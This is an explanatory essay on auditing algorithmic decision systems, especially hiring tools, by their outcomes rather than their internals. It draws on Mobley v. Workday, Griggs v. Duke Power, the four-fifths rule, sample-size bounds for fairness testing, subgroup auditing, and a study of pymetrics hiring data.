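# Detecting algorithmic harm from outcomes, without understanding the model

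## What is an outcome audit, and what does it claim to do without?

An outcome audit evaluates a decision-making system by what happens to the people it affects. The auditor studies decisions and their consequences (who got the interview, who got the loan, who later repaid it) and does not examine how the system works. Social scientists and lawyers checked landlords and employers this way decades before anyone tried it on software. Many researchers who study algorithms now think the same approach can find harm in a system that nobody fully understands.

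A pending American lawsuit gives an idea of what this involves. Derek Mobley lost his IT job in 2017 and applied for new ones through Workday, whose software employers use to receive and screen applications. Manasturean reports in *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* that he sent over 150 applications and heard nothing for nine months. Then he received an email about one of the jobs at 1:30 on a weekend morning and concluded that no human had sent it. "I'm smelling the smoke, not necessarily seeing the fire," he says in The American Bazaar's *Rejected 150 times* (2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its tools screen people out unfairly by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". In July 2026 the judge, Rita Lin,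 refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court had decided by then who is right.

Mobley knows only his own rejections, but an auditor with the selection records can compare age groups, even if the records show only each applicant's age and whether an employer took the application further. In an invented example, 20,000 people under forty apply and 3,000 get an interview, while 10,000 people aged forty or over apply and 900 get one. The selection rates are 15% and 9%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rough American standard.

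Workday's statement about training doesn't affect that arithmetic, since a tool can ignore age or illness and still sort people by things that correlate with them. The plaintiffs now allege something like this, pointing to employment gaps and medical leave, which they call "commonly correlated" with conditions such as cancer and asthma. They added this because Judge Lin had dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim for not including any factual allegation about how the products discriminated on that ground, HR Dive reports. So at least one claim needed some explanation of the mechanism, even in a case about effects.

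The auditor also could not tell from these records whether the older applicants were equally qualified, whether the software or a recruiter produced the gap, or whether Mobley himself would have got an interview under a fairer process.

### Outputs, outcomes and access

An *output* is what the system itself returns, such as a score, a recommendation or a text. An *outcome* is what then happens to a person. If software rejects applicants automatically, the two are practically the same. If a recruiter can overrule the score, they can differ, so auditing the outputs is no longer enough to audit the outcomes. Laws do not always specify which an audit must cover. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability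 and Back* that the city's rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

A model's *internals* are its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input), its code and its chain of reasoning. *Black-box access* is only the ability to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Cen and Alur compare auditing with black-box access to crash-testing a car, and auditing with access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

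Selection records document real decisions about real people, but an auditor cannot use them to find out what would have happened to a slightly different applicant. Black-box access lets the auditor test this by submitting invented CVs, though the results don't affect whether anyone gets a job.

People use the word "audit" for at least three procedures here, and they answer different questions.

One way to audit outcomes is to choose the inputs and compare the outputs. Social scientists test human decision-makers this way. They send employers equivalent CVs, some under the name Emily and others under the name Lakisha, and count the replies. The names are assigned at random, so a difference in replies points to the name as the cause. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to government economists who looked for racial discrimination in American housing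 in the 1970s.

Another method is to compare decisions across groups, as in the invented Workday figures. Such comparisons use real decisions about real applicants, but nothing is randomly assigned, so the groups may differ in ways that matter for the job.

The remaining procedure compares decisions with what later happened, such as whether the borrower repaid or the new hire did well. It requires *ground truth*, the actual outcome the decision was meant to predict. Only this check can show whether the decisions served their stated purpose.

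A system can pass a test that swaps names and fail one that compares selection rates. A screening tool might give a CV the same score whether the name on it is Emily or Lakisha, but still select Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants because it marks down something else that is more common on Black applicants' CVs.

### From the power station to the platform

The comparison of groups got its legal force from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Duke Power had openly confined its Black employees to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. In 1965 the company dropped that policy but required a high-school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day the federal ban on employment discrimination (Title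 VII of the Civil Rights Act) took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests for any job outside Labor. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so the tests would have excluded about half of them.

The appeals court found no violation because it found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not dispute the finding about intent, but it reversed the judgment. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had directed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". If a requirement shuts out Black applicants, the employer has to show that it relates to job performance.

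The Court cited two pairs of figures. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, according to the 1960 census. In a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. Neither pair describes Duke Power's own applicants.

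The Court also used the company's records to compare the diploma requirement with how employees later performed. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the requirement existed had continued to work satisfactorily and win promotions. Between July 1965 and November 1966, non-graduates made up nearly the same share of promoted white employees as of the white workforce. The diploma did not seem to predict much about performance. Neither comparison depends on which questions the tests contained. The justices attributed the racial gap to inferior schooling under segregation in North Carolina, but they did not explain how the tests themselves worked.

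Lawyers only later called this doctrine *disparate impact*, as Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* notes. In 1989 the Supreme Court shifted more of the burden of proof onto the people suing. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the original ruling into statute, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC had earlier backed Mobley in court, but the order is addressed to federal agencies, and his private suit has continued without them.

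Griggs concerned a written test and a diploma, which anyone could read. Regulators at first tried to make software readable too. In the 1980s American Airlines owned the reservation system SABRE and had arranged for it to list American's flights ahead of better ones. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues begin with this episode but argue that disclosure would no longer be enough, because a discriminatory algorithm will not contain a line of code that checks for race and then discriminates. Its behaviour depends as much on the data it receives as on the code. They cite the website Reddit, which published part of its ranking algorithm; expert programmers then publicly disagreed about what that part did.

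They set out five designs for an algorithm audit:

| Design | What the auditor does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm | Companies keep it secret, and reading it may not reveal how it behaves |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what a platform showed them, or collects it with their consent | Faulty memory, unrepresentative samples, no random assignment |
| Scraping audit | Sends a platform repeated automated queries | Terms of service and American computer-crime law; no random assignment |
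| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen traits | The same legal risks, plus false data on the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people, often for pay, to act as testers | Cost |

They thought crowdsourcing was the most promising, partly for the odd legal reason that paying people to behave like a program was less risky than using a program that posed as a person. Only the code audit requires access to the system's internals. The other four mostly record outputs, such as search results, prices and recommendations, which don't show what a user lost because of a bad search result. The user audit comes closest to showing that loss, and is an early relative of the systems that now collect reports from affected people.

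In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six co-authors called transparency "a naive solution" because source code may not reveal what a program does, nobody can test every input, and a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone has examined it. They proposed building technical guarantees into systems from the start. They also had doubts about the value of auditing, writing that watching inputs and outputs "tells an analyst very little about why differential behavior was observed".

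Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, defended auditing in reply to Kroll and his co-authors, describing it as a way to promote transparency rather than a rival to it. She argues mainly that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, where technical guarantees don't apply. Kroll and his co-authors had suggested that a hiring model trained on data biased against women could correct itself if the employer hired some low-scoring candidates at random and tracked their performance. But if biased supervisors write the performance reviews, or harassment makes it harder for women to do their work, the women hired at random will also seem to do badly, and the model will learn the same bias again. Kim concludes that observing actual outcomes is the only way to determine whether a system has discriminatory effects.

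Kroll and his co-authors feared that *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) might bar companies from correcting an algorithm after an audit. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because nearly all the promotions would have gone to white candidates. Kim reads the ruling more narrowly. In her view, New Haven took something away from identifiable people who had studied for an announced exam, while an employer that changes its algorithm for future applicants takes nothing from anyone.

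Kim's example is a call centre that receives thousands of applications a month and lets software pick the top tenth. After several months, the employer notices that the software disproportionately screens out racial minorities, re-examines the process, finds that some data inputs bias the results without justification, and changes the process. The example is persuasive about detection, but it also shows the limits of detection, because the employer had to examine the system's inputs to repair it. Kim grants that auditing alone cannot identify precisely when and how discrimination occurs.

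### The position at its strongest

Cen and Alur make the most careful case for auditing a model without examining its internals. They argue that an auditor can't determine how the finished system behaves from its training data, training procedure or untrained architecture, because the same ingredients can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Black-box access provides evidence about the finished system itself. It also protects the company's trade secrets, and auditors can use it before release. Black-box audits are also "model agnostic", meaning that the same audit still works if developers replace the architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their form.

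Their formal definition makes this exact. Write *f* for the system, with *f(x)* equal to 1 if it selects applicant *x* and 0 if it does not. The auditor expresses a requirement as a function *g*, and the system complies if *g(f)* ≤ 0. For equal selection rates between groups G₁ and G₂, up to a tolerance η, the function is

*g(f)* = | E[*f(x)* | G₁] − E[*f(x)* | G₂] | − η

where E[*f(x)* | G₁] is simply the selection rate in group G₁. With the invented rates of 15% and 9% and a tolerance of five percentage points, *g(f)* is 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, and the system fails. The internals of *f* appear nowhere in the formula. For New York's law, which as Cen and Alur put it concerns "the outcome and not the process", they see no clear need for anything beyond black-box access and knowledge of the applicant pool.

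An auditor has only a sample, so the audit becomes a hypothesis test, and someone must choose the starting presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance until the data refute it, an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible, whereas a presumption of non-compliance means the employer must supply the evidence. New York's rules require enough data to be "statistically significant" without specifying which presumption applies. This is confusing because, under a presumption of compliance, no amount of data can yield a statistically significant finding that a tool is fair.

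Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum that is "not always sufficient". It cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and it may not give an injured person what they need for a legal remedy. In one of their examples, from around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, but someone who had read the formula might have questioned it earlier.

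An outcome audit requires an observable outcome, but an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. It also requires identifiable victims, but New York's rules forbid auditors to infer race or sex, so an applicant who left those boxes blank drops out of the corresponding comparison. Feedback also has to arrive in time to be useful. Mobley lost his job in 2017, sued in 2023, and obtained preliminary certification of a nationwide group of age claimants in 2025.

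Finally, the system has to behave the same during an audit as it does otherwise. Sandvig and colleagues say the subjects of a classic audit study must not know about it. Cen and Alur think software is better suited to auditing than people are, since recruiters can misreport their preferences while the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to what the system would do in practice. Yet among the limitations they say still need to be addressed is how to ensure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system's behaviour.

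## Why would the test not get harder as the model gets more complex?

Suppose that the outcomes are visible, the groups are known, and the system behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking it. The auditor still has to decide how many people to look at. For a comparison between two groups, that number doesn't increase with the model's complexity, even from ten weights to a trillion. This doesn't follow just from black-box audits being "model agnostic", as Cen and Alur put it, but the proof is short.

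### Two rates and the gap between them

Call the rate at which the system harms people in group A *p*ₐ, and the rate for group B *p*ᵦ. A harm here is any event that the auditor can record as yes or no, such as a rejection. The auditor draws *n* people at random from each group, counts the harms and divides by *n*. Each person contributes a 1 or a 0. For data like this, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an estimated rate misses the true rate *p* by more than some amount *t*:

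P(| estimate − *p* | > *t*) ≤ 2·exp(−2*nt*²)

The auditor wants the estimated gap to be within ε of the true gap. It will be if each rate is within ε/2, because at worst the two errors add up. With *t* = ε/2, the right-hand side becomes 2·exp(−*n*ε²/2). If each rate has at most a δ/2 chance of missing by that much, the chance that either one misses is at most δ. So the auditor needs 2·exp(−*n*ε²/2) ≤ δ/2, and solving for *n* gives

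*n* ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(4/δ)

An auditor who wants the measured gap to be within five percentage points of the true gap, with at most a one in twenty chance of a larger error, sets ε = δ = 0.05. Then 2/ε² is 800 and ln(80) is about 4.382, so the auditor needs 3,506 people in each group.

The test's formula includes no property of the model. The auditor sees each case only as a 1 or a 0, and the inequality holds for anything that produces independent 1s and 0s at a fixed rate, whether a recruiter, a ten-line formula or a neural network.

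| What changes | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Starting point: ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 | 3,506 |
| The model has a trillion weights instead of ten | 3,506 |
| The auditor accepts only a one-in-ten-billion chance of error | 19,530 |
| The auditor wants the gap to within one percentage point | 87,641 |

Increasing the precision of the test adds far more people to the required sample than increasing its confidence. These sample sizes are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. The usual textbook approximation needs at most 769 people per group for the first row, and it has no term for the model either.

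In the invented hiring example, 15% of 20,000 younger applicants and 9% of 10,000 older ones got an interview. If those applicants are a random sample of the people the tool handles, 10,000 in the smaller group is enough to estimate each rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. The impact ratio is then at most about 0.78, so the auditor can conclude that the tool fails the four-fifths rule. With only 3,506 applicants in each group and the same observed rates, the guarantee would not rule out a ratio as high as 0.92, so the auditor could not tell whether the tool fails.

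### Could a cleverer auditor do better?

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) examines when an auditor can beat random sampling by choosing queries strategically. This is possible if the model is simple and the auditor knows what type of model it is. A linear classifier, for example, adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes above some threshold. The auditor can find where its output changes along each input by repeatedly halving the range, and then calculate the gap. For populations that follow a bell curve, the number of queries grows roughly with the number of inputs. Based on the step count in the paper's algorithm, ten inputs take several hundred queries at one-point precision, whereas random sampling takes about 175,000.

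This shortcut isn't available for richer types of model. Yan and Zhang prove that if a type of model can produce enough different patterns of answers, every strategy needs on the order of 1/ε² queries in the worst case, which is what random sampling needs anyway. So auditing a simple model can take fewer queries than the formula gives, but making the model more complex can't raise the number above it.

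*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) tested the idea on actual classifiers. Its tool, VeriFair, draws artificial people from a statistical model of the population, runs the classifier on them, and stops once it has enough data to decide whether a fairness rule holds. The paper compared VeriFair with FairSquare, an earlier tool that analyses the classifier's structure mathematically. FairSquare gives a stronger guarantee because its answers are never wrong, while VeriFair's chance of a wrong answer was set at one in ten billion.

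On 39 small problems, where the largest decision tree had 44 nodes and no neural network had more than two hidden units, FairSquare ran past its 15-minute limit four times. VeriFair finished all of them within 200 seconds, although FairSquare was faster on some of the easiest. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) reports a sharper contrast on six other networks: FairSquare settled none of them within 15 minutes, and VeriFair settled all six. (The method which that paper proposes was faster still.)

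Bastani and colleagues also used VeriFair to test whether a network that recognises sketches of dogs did as well on sketches from outside the United States as on American ones. This network and the one that generated the sketches had about 16 million parameters combined. VeriFair needed 28,000 sketches and about ten minutes, whereas it had needed 524,166 artificial people to test one decision tree with 14 nodes.

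The test's difficulty depended on how close the measured ratio was to the required one. The foreign sketches had about 0.59 times the recognition rate of the American ones, far below the 0.85 that the rule required. When the researchers lowered the requirement to 0.59, VeriFair still had no answer after 96 hours. The tree was presumably nearer to its own threshold. The two tests also used different definitions of fairness, so this doesn't show that big networks are easier to audit than small trees.

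VeriFair takes longer when each run of the model takes longer, so a trillion-weight model would be slower and more expensive to query. An auditor who works from records of past decisions avoids this delay and expense, because the company has already run the model.

### What the formula assumes

The guarantee depends on five conditions, none of which the arithmetic can check.

- The cases are a random sample of real use. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that outside auditors rarely know how the data are distributed and generally have to make up a finite set of queries. That can give a very precise estimate of how a system treats people who don't exist. The cases also have to be independent: if an employer cancels a vacancy and rejects all 100 applicants, the auditor has learned about one decision.
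- The model stays fixed. Owners often change models after an audit, which is the problem that *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies, and model capacity starts to matter if the provider can adapt the model to the auditor's questions, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, found.
- Someone can score the harm, either as yes or no or as a number between fixed limits.
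- The auditor knows which group each person belongs to.
- The answers are honest, meaning that the records or replies are what the system really produced.

### Many overlapping groups

Equal rates for large groups can hide very unequal rates within them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population that is half black and half white, and half male and half female, with race and sex independent of each other. A classifier selects all black men, all white women and nobody else, so it selects 50% of each race and 50% of each sex. An auditor who checks race and sex separately will find no gap, even though the classifier rejects every black woman.

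The natural response is to check combinations of attributes, and ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 of them. To estimate every group's rate to within ε/2, the auditor has to spread the permitted chance of error over *K* groups instead of two, so the formula becomes *n* ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(2*K*/δ). With the same ε and δ as before, 1,024 groups require 8,497 people per group, which is less than two and a half times the number for two groups because *K* appears only inside the logarithm.

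But the auditor needs 8,497 people in each of those groups, or about 8.7 million in total, and many groups won't have that many members. If the 30,000 applicants in the hiring example were spread evenly over the 1,024 groups, each would contain about 29 people, enough to estimate a group's rate only to within 25 percentage points. Real applicants would not be spread evenly, so some groups would probably be empty.

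Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population and limiting the product. A dataset on the order of *d*/ε² people is then enough for all 2ᵈ groups that *d* attributes define. So the data needed grow in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups doubles with each added attribute. But the measure can miss severe harm to small groups. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, the product is at most 0.001, even if the system rejects every member and accepts almost everyone else. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition lets the auditor ignore small groups, and say that some such allowance is statistically necessary.

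An auditor who does not discount small groups needs more cases. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove that testing the single worst gap on randomly sampled people takes a number of cases at least proportional to the number of groups. They propose testing, roughly, the average gap among a chosen share of the worst-treated groups. The required number of cases then grows only with the square root of the number of groups. If the auditor can choose people by group instead of sampling them at random, the requirement does not depend on the number of groups. But a model can pass this test while treating a few groups badly.

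All of this concerns how much data the auditor needs. Finding the mistreated group within the data is a separate problem. A computer can easily check the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes, but fifty attributes give more than a quadrillion.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a problem that learning theorists already knew to be hard. In that problem, the task is to find a rule that predicts noisy data noticeably better than chance, provided a given family of simple rules contains a good enough one. Here, the data are the system's decisions, and the rules predict them from protected attributes alone. If the system treats some subgroup differently, knowing who belongs to it helps predict the decisions. In the example above, the rule "rejected if a black woman, otherwise selected" is right about every black woman and two-thirds of everyone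 else, which makes it right 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

A fast method for finding mistreated subgroups would also give a fast method for weak agnostic learning. This is because, when a system selects half of all people, any rule that predicts whom it selects better than guessing picks out a subgroup that the system treats differently. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method for either task can be fast in every case, even if the subgroups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

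This difficulty comes from the family of groups the auditor wants to search, not the model's size. The model affects the problem only through its decisions, and the auditor doesn't need to know what other data it uses. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives a related result about data. An auditor who tries to learn "bias probes", functions chosen from a set of possible comparisons, needs more queries as that set becomes more complex, even if the model's owner is honest. Learning such a function is a much bigger task than estimating one gap.

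The hardness result describes the worst case, and ordinary methods often work. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for mistreated subgroups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. They used this search to train classifiers whose false-positive rates were roughly equal across a very large family of subgroups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up in which common techniques for making models fair often closed the gaps between large groups but left substantial gaps between the combined ones, so the search seems worth doing.

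If a search finds a mistreated subgroup, the auditor can confirm the finding on fresh data, but if it finds none, the model may be fair or the search may have been too weak. The auditor also has to choose the family of groups before searching, because every imperfect classifier mistreats the group of people it misclassifies.

### Rare harms

Some harms are serious enough to matter even if they occur only once in a million uses. Suppose a harm occurs with probability *p* each time someone uses a system. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent uses is (1−*p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the auditor needs (1−*p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1−*p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1−*p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* has to be about 3/*p*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

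To show that a harm occurs less than once in a million uses, an auditor needs about three million uses with no harm. If one harm occurs, the auditor needs about 4.7 million. The sample of 7,012 people was enough to compare two groups, but it would only let an auditor rule out harm rates above about one in 2,300. Yet at a rate of one in a million, a system used 100 million times a day would harm 100 people daily.

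Somebody also has to judge each use. At one minute each, three million uses take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. An auditor who relies on real cases must also wait for them to happen. Comparing two groups takes even more data, because the auditor needs to see several harms before they can tell a real difference in the groups' harm rates from chance.

None of these numbers depends on the model, but a simple model can give the auditor an alternative to sampling. If the model is a formula with ten weights, the auditor can read it and work out whether the harmful combination of inputs is possible, without collecting three million cases. FairSquare does something similar for fairness rules, but it struggled with a network of just two hidden units. For a very large model, sampling may be the only option left, even when it requires millions of cases.

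Sampling is also poorly suited to harms that somebody causes on purpose. If an attacker searches for the one input that makes a system fail, the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor measure of the danger. Bastani and colleagues note that their method can't verify robustness to this kind of attack, because that requires solving an optimisation problem over the model's inputs instead of estimating an average.

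### What "complexity-agnostic" can mean

A more complex model does not make the test harder if the auditor is only estimating a rate, or a gap between rates, that was specified in advance, using a random sample of a fixed system's cases. The number of cases needed depends on the precision and confidence the auditor wants, the number and size of the groups, and how rare the harm is. If these are the same for two models, the auditor needs the same number of cases for both, even if one model is much more complex.

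Even for a model with ten weights, ruling out a one-in-a-million harm by sampling still takes three million uses without that harm. The test also can't answer questions about the worst a system could do, because it measures an average over ordinary cases.

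## How does a disparate-impact test work, and what has it found?

The usual American test for unequal selection checks whether the gap between two groups is large enough to matter in practice and larger than chance would easily produce. Auditors use the four-fifths rule for the first check and a standard significance test for the second. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. If a group's figures fail both checks, the auditor reports *adverse impact* against that group.

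### The test step by step

The auditor chooses which decision to test, such as the software's recommendation or the job offer, and which groups to compare. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool recommends 240 of 400 white applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%), the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

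The auditor then works out how easily chance could have produced that gap. If the tool treated both groups alike, they would share one underlying selection rate, and the best estimate of it is the rate for everyone together: 285 of 500, or 57%. Call this pooled rate *p̂*, the two groups' selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, and their numbers of applicants *n*₁ and *n*₂. The test statistic is

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[ *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

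The denominator is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance, here √(0.57 × 0.43 × 0.0125), or about 5.5 percentage points. The real gap of 15 points is about 2.7 times as large, so *z* is about 2.7. The conventional threshold is 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone exceeds about 5% of the time. The tool's *z* is above that threshold, so it fails this part of the test too.

At a smaller employer, the same rates may not produce a statistically significant gap. If the tool recommends 48 of 80 white applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is still 0.75, but *z* is only about 1.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a fifth of the time. At the same rates and ratio of white to Black applicants, the employer would need about 262 applicants for *z* to reach 1.96. A small employer can therefore treat people just as unequally as a large one without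 the test detecting it.

| Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio | *z* | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 of 400 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 48 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 1.2 | Not shown |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.83 | 14.2 | No, the ratio is above 0.8 |
| 9,800 of 10,000 | 8,500 of 10,000 | 0.87 | 33.0 | No, the ratio is above 0.8 |

In the last row, the tool rejects people in the second group seven and a half times as often as people in the first (15% against 2%), yet it passes because the four-fifths rule compares selection rates, not rejection rates. The rule is much stricter when selection is rare. Selection rates of 3% and 2% fail, with a ratio of 0.67, although they differ by only one percentage point.

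### Four million job applications

Outside researchers rarely get the records they need to run this test on a commercial hiring tool. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained such records for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under their agreement with the company, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information before publication but could not veto the findings.

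Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and the study counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications did not get one. Bommasani and colleagues treat that as a rejection, since a recruiter with thousands of applications is unlikely to look at the ones marked "do not recommend".

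They first pooled all the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white applicants, is 0.90, so every group passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result. The difference between Black and white applicants is certainly not due to chance (*z* is around 40 with this many applications), but it is too small to break the rule.

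But federal guidance applies the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. A test that wrongly flags one fair position in twenty would flag about 39 of the 772 positions even if all were fair. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from least to most likely to be luck and requires stronger evidence than a single test would. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%.

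| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, not of all 1,746. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The affected positions were popular, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, the models would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. The number for Asian applicants is 29,320.

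Far fewer positions showed adverse impact by sex, with 17 against women and one against men. Results were worse for groups defined by both race and sex. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Part of this may come from the method, because the benchmark is whichever group has the highest rate, and that rate is more likely to be high by luck when there are more and smaller groups. The 1.96 threshold is designed for two groups chosen in advance. This also affects the main results to some extent. White applicants had the highest pooled rate, but their average ratio across positions was 0.96 instead of 1, so another group was the benchmark in some positions.

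Even so, this can't be the whole explanation, because 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and only four against white applicants. The finding is surprising because pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before using it. A company-funded study of seven models confirmed that their training included this constraint. The games also don't ask for a name or an address, which other hiring tools can use as proxies for race. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models, so they can't say what went wrong. Applicants may have played the games differently from the people on whom pymetrics had checked the model.

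### What pooling hides

The pooled results passed while dozens of positions failed. An invented employer with two jobs shows how this can happen.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67, against Black applicants |
| Office job | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67, against white applicants |
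| Both jobs pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the test easily, with a *z* of about 6.3. When the auditor combines the results for the jobs, the disparities cancel and the employer looks fair. But the office job's preference for Black applicants doesn't help a Black applicant who wanted the warehouse job.

Cancellation can't explain much of the pymetrics result, since so few positions disadvantaged white applicants. Dilution probably matters more. Suppose ten jobs of equal size each select 60% of white applicants. Nine also select 60% of Black applicants, but the tenth selects only 30%, a ratio of 0.5. Pooled across all ten jobs, the rate for Black applicants is 57% and the ratio is 0.95. Even pooling by type of occupation hid nearly all the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the average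 ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on only eight and ten positions respectively.

Pooling jobs can also create a racial gap that exists in no single job. Suppose one job has an acceptance rate of 80% and another has a rate of 20%, with no difference by race. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants choose the first job, 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose the second, and the rest of each group choose the other job, the pooled acceptance rates are 68% for white applicants and 32% for Black applicants.

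Testing each job separately avoids both errors but leaves much less data for each test. The average pymetrics position received 2,404 applications, of which fewer than 100 came from people who said they were Black. With about 90 Black and 340 white applicants, and selection rates near the average, the gap between the two groups' selection rates has to reach roughly 12 percentage points before *z* passes 1.96. The four-fifths rule would set its limit at about the same gap, so the average position is only just large enough to test. Correcting for multiple tests makes the required gap larger still.

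### Rejected everywhere

Testing one position at a time can't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues could follow individuals across employers, so they also measured how often someone who applied to several positions was recommended for none of them. They call this *systemic rejection*.

Some of it will happen by chance. If someone applies to *k* positions with selection rates *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, and the decisions are independent, the chance of rejection by all of them is

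(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₖ)

If each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation. In the pymetrics data, 10% got none. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, the rate was 4%, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. The observed rate was higher than independent decisions would predict at every number of applications the study compared.

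The decisions might not be independent because pymetrics stores a person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against someone at several companies. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models in use at more than one company, and anyone who applied to two jobs with the same model got the same score twice. Few applicants did this, so most of the excess came from different models that scored the same game results similarly.

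For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The formula for independent decisions predicted that 33.3% of applicants with four applications would hear back from nobody, and the observed figure was 28.9%. Over the whole dataset, a statistical test found no significant difference between the predicted and observed results.

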